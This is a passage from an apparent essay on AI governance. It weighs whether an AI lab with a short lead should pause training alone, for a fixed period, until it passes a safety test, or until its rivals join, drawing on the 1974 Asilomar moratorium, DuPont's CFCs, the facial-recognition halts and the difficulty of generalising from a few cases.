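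The claim that a pause by one company leaves the field's speed unchanged also conflicts with Amodei's admission that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If the leader speeds up its rivals by showing them what is possible and giving them a target to match, its pause should slow them down at least a little.

Amodei also says in a footnote that a company can still encourage better safety practices when it isn't in the lead, although less powerfully. Mowshowitz uses this to argue that if Anthropic could do much of the same good from second place, falling back would do less harm than Amodei's argument implies.

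The most doubtful assumption is that the next company would be less careful, since each company may believe this about its rivals. A company might believe figures like the 80 and 60 per cent above about itself, but nobody else has any reason to accept them.

The opposite argument is strong against a company pausing alone for longer than its lead lasts, but fairly weak against a shorter solo pause. Anthropic seems to have reached much the same conclusion, since it unilaterally delayed a training run five months after its report.

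### A lab with a three-month lead

Suppose an AI lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and its managers are worried about the model they plan to train next. They could pause for a fixed period, or until their safety work passes a test, or until their rivals agree to pause too.

A fixed pause of six weeks would probably leave the lab in front. The 1974 moratorium favours this choice, because a conference already planned for early 1975 gave the scientists reason to expect that their sacrifice would be short. It also suggests that the managers should decide beforehand what they want to learn, so that they have an answer if somebody asks what has changed, as Singer asked Watson. Amazon's example shows that a company may switch to "until further notice" when the date arrives. DuPont brought its deadline forward when the evidence on ozone worsened, and the lab could likewise agree to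 extend its pause if it found something alarming.

If the lab uses six weeks of its lead now, it has about seven left for a later model that may be more dangerous. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* gives a reason to pause later: more capable AI systems can do more safety research per week. But this assumes that the risk stays fairly low until then. A rival may also catch up if the lab keeps waiting for a better moment.

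A pause that ends when the lab passes a test seems more sensible because it lasts as long as the problem does, but the lab would judge its own results, as DuPont did for thirteen years. Microsoft has kept to its condition for selling facial recognition to police since 2020, but waiting costs it very little. Our lab would lose its lead after three months, which would give its managers a strong motive to decide that the test had been too strict.

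Asilomar offers a better model, because it let work resume in stages instead of setting a single pass mark. An AI lab could similarly resume small training runs before large ones. Somebody would still have to set the safety thresholds, as in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, and Barnett and Scher think justified confidence could take decades of research, far longer than a three-month lead. If the lab uses a test, it should choose one it can realistically pass or fail within its lead, and let an outsider judge the result.

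The precedents give the least support to pausing until rivals join. Specialist vendors of facial recognition never joined Amazon and Microsoft in pausing, so a lab that waited for every rival might wait forever. DuPont kept selling CFCs until its competitors faced the same limits. When Berg alone halted his work in 1971, others made the discovery, but scientists observed the joint moratorium of 1974.

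These cases support promising to stop if rivals also stop. Anthropic made a cautious version of this promise in June, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. A company that makes such a promise gives up nothing until rivals agree to stop, so the promise puts little pressure on them to agree.

Lifland's group recommends the reverse order for the United States as a whole, which would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it was serious, and then negotiate. If the talks failed and China kept racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. A single lab could borrow this idea by stopping for six weeks and announcing what would persuade it to stop for longer. If nobody responded, it would keep its lead. The lab's lawyers would need to make sure the announcement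 did not become an illegal agreement with competitors.

Judging by these precedents, a short fixed pause with a public offer to extend it looks like the best option. It is also the cheapest, and it probably looks best partly because companies have seldom tried anything more expensive.

### How much a few famous cases can support

A single example is enough to refute a claim that something never or always happens. The 1974 moratorium shows that rivals can stop together without a law, and the facial-recognition halts show that a halt by famous companies does not always change the market.

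Estimating how often companies stop is much harder, because the well-known cases are remembered for having involved a halt. Suppose historians have found ten halts. If companies had faced a comparable choice 20 times, they stopped half the time, but if they had faced it 2,000 times, they stopped once in 200. An eleventh example would hardly help to show which rate is closer to the truth. Maas is right that forgotten cases of restraint would raise the number of halts, but there must also be many forgotten occasions on which a company considered stopping and carried on.

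The three main cases are also too few to show what made a halt succeed, because they differ from one another in all seven features in the table and in others. The recombinant DNA moratorium may have held because the field was small, because scientists needed to publish, or because it lasted only seven months. Each explanation has a different implication for AI.

People who agree on the facts of a case can still draw opposite lessons from it. In the 2023 debate, Gerald Monroe took the spread of nuclear weapons to many countries as evidence that a pause was impossible. Manheim replied that more countries would have built the weapons without treaties, though he later said Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had thought. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds a similar split over the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to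 put atomic energy under international control. Researchers mostly treat it as a cautionary tale, but some also value it for widening the range of ideas that governments were willing to discuss.

AI Impacts' collection consists of technologies that somebody passed up. Studying such cases is a sensible way to find out whether restraint is possible, but an AI company's rivals can't use them to estimate how likely that company is to show restraint. A fairer test would select cases in which companies had good reason to stop, without regard to what they did next, and count how many stopped.
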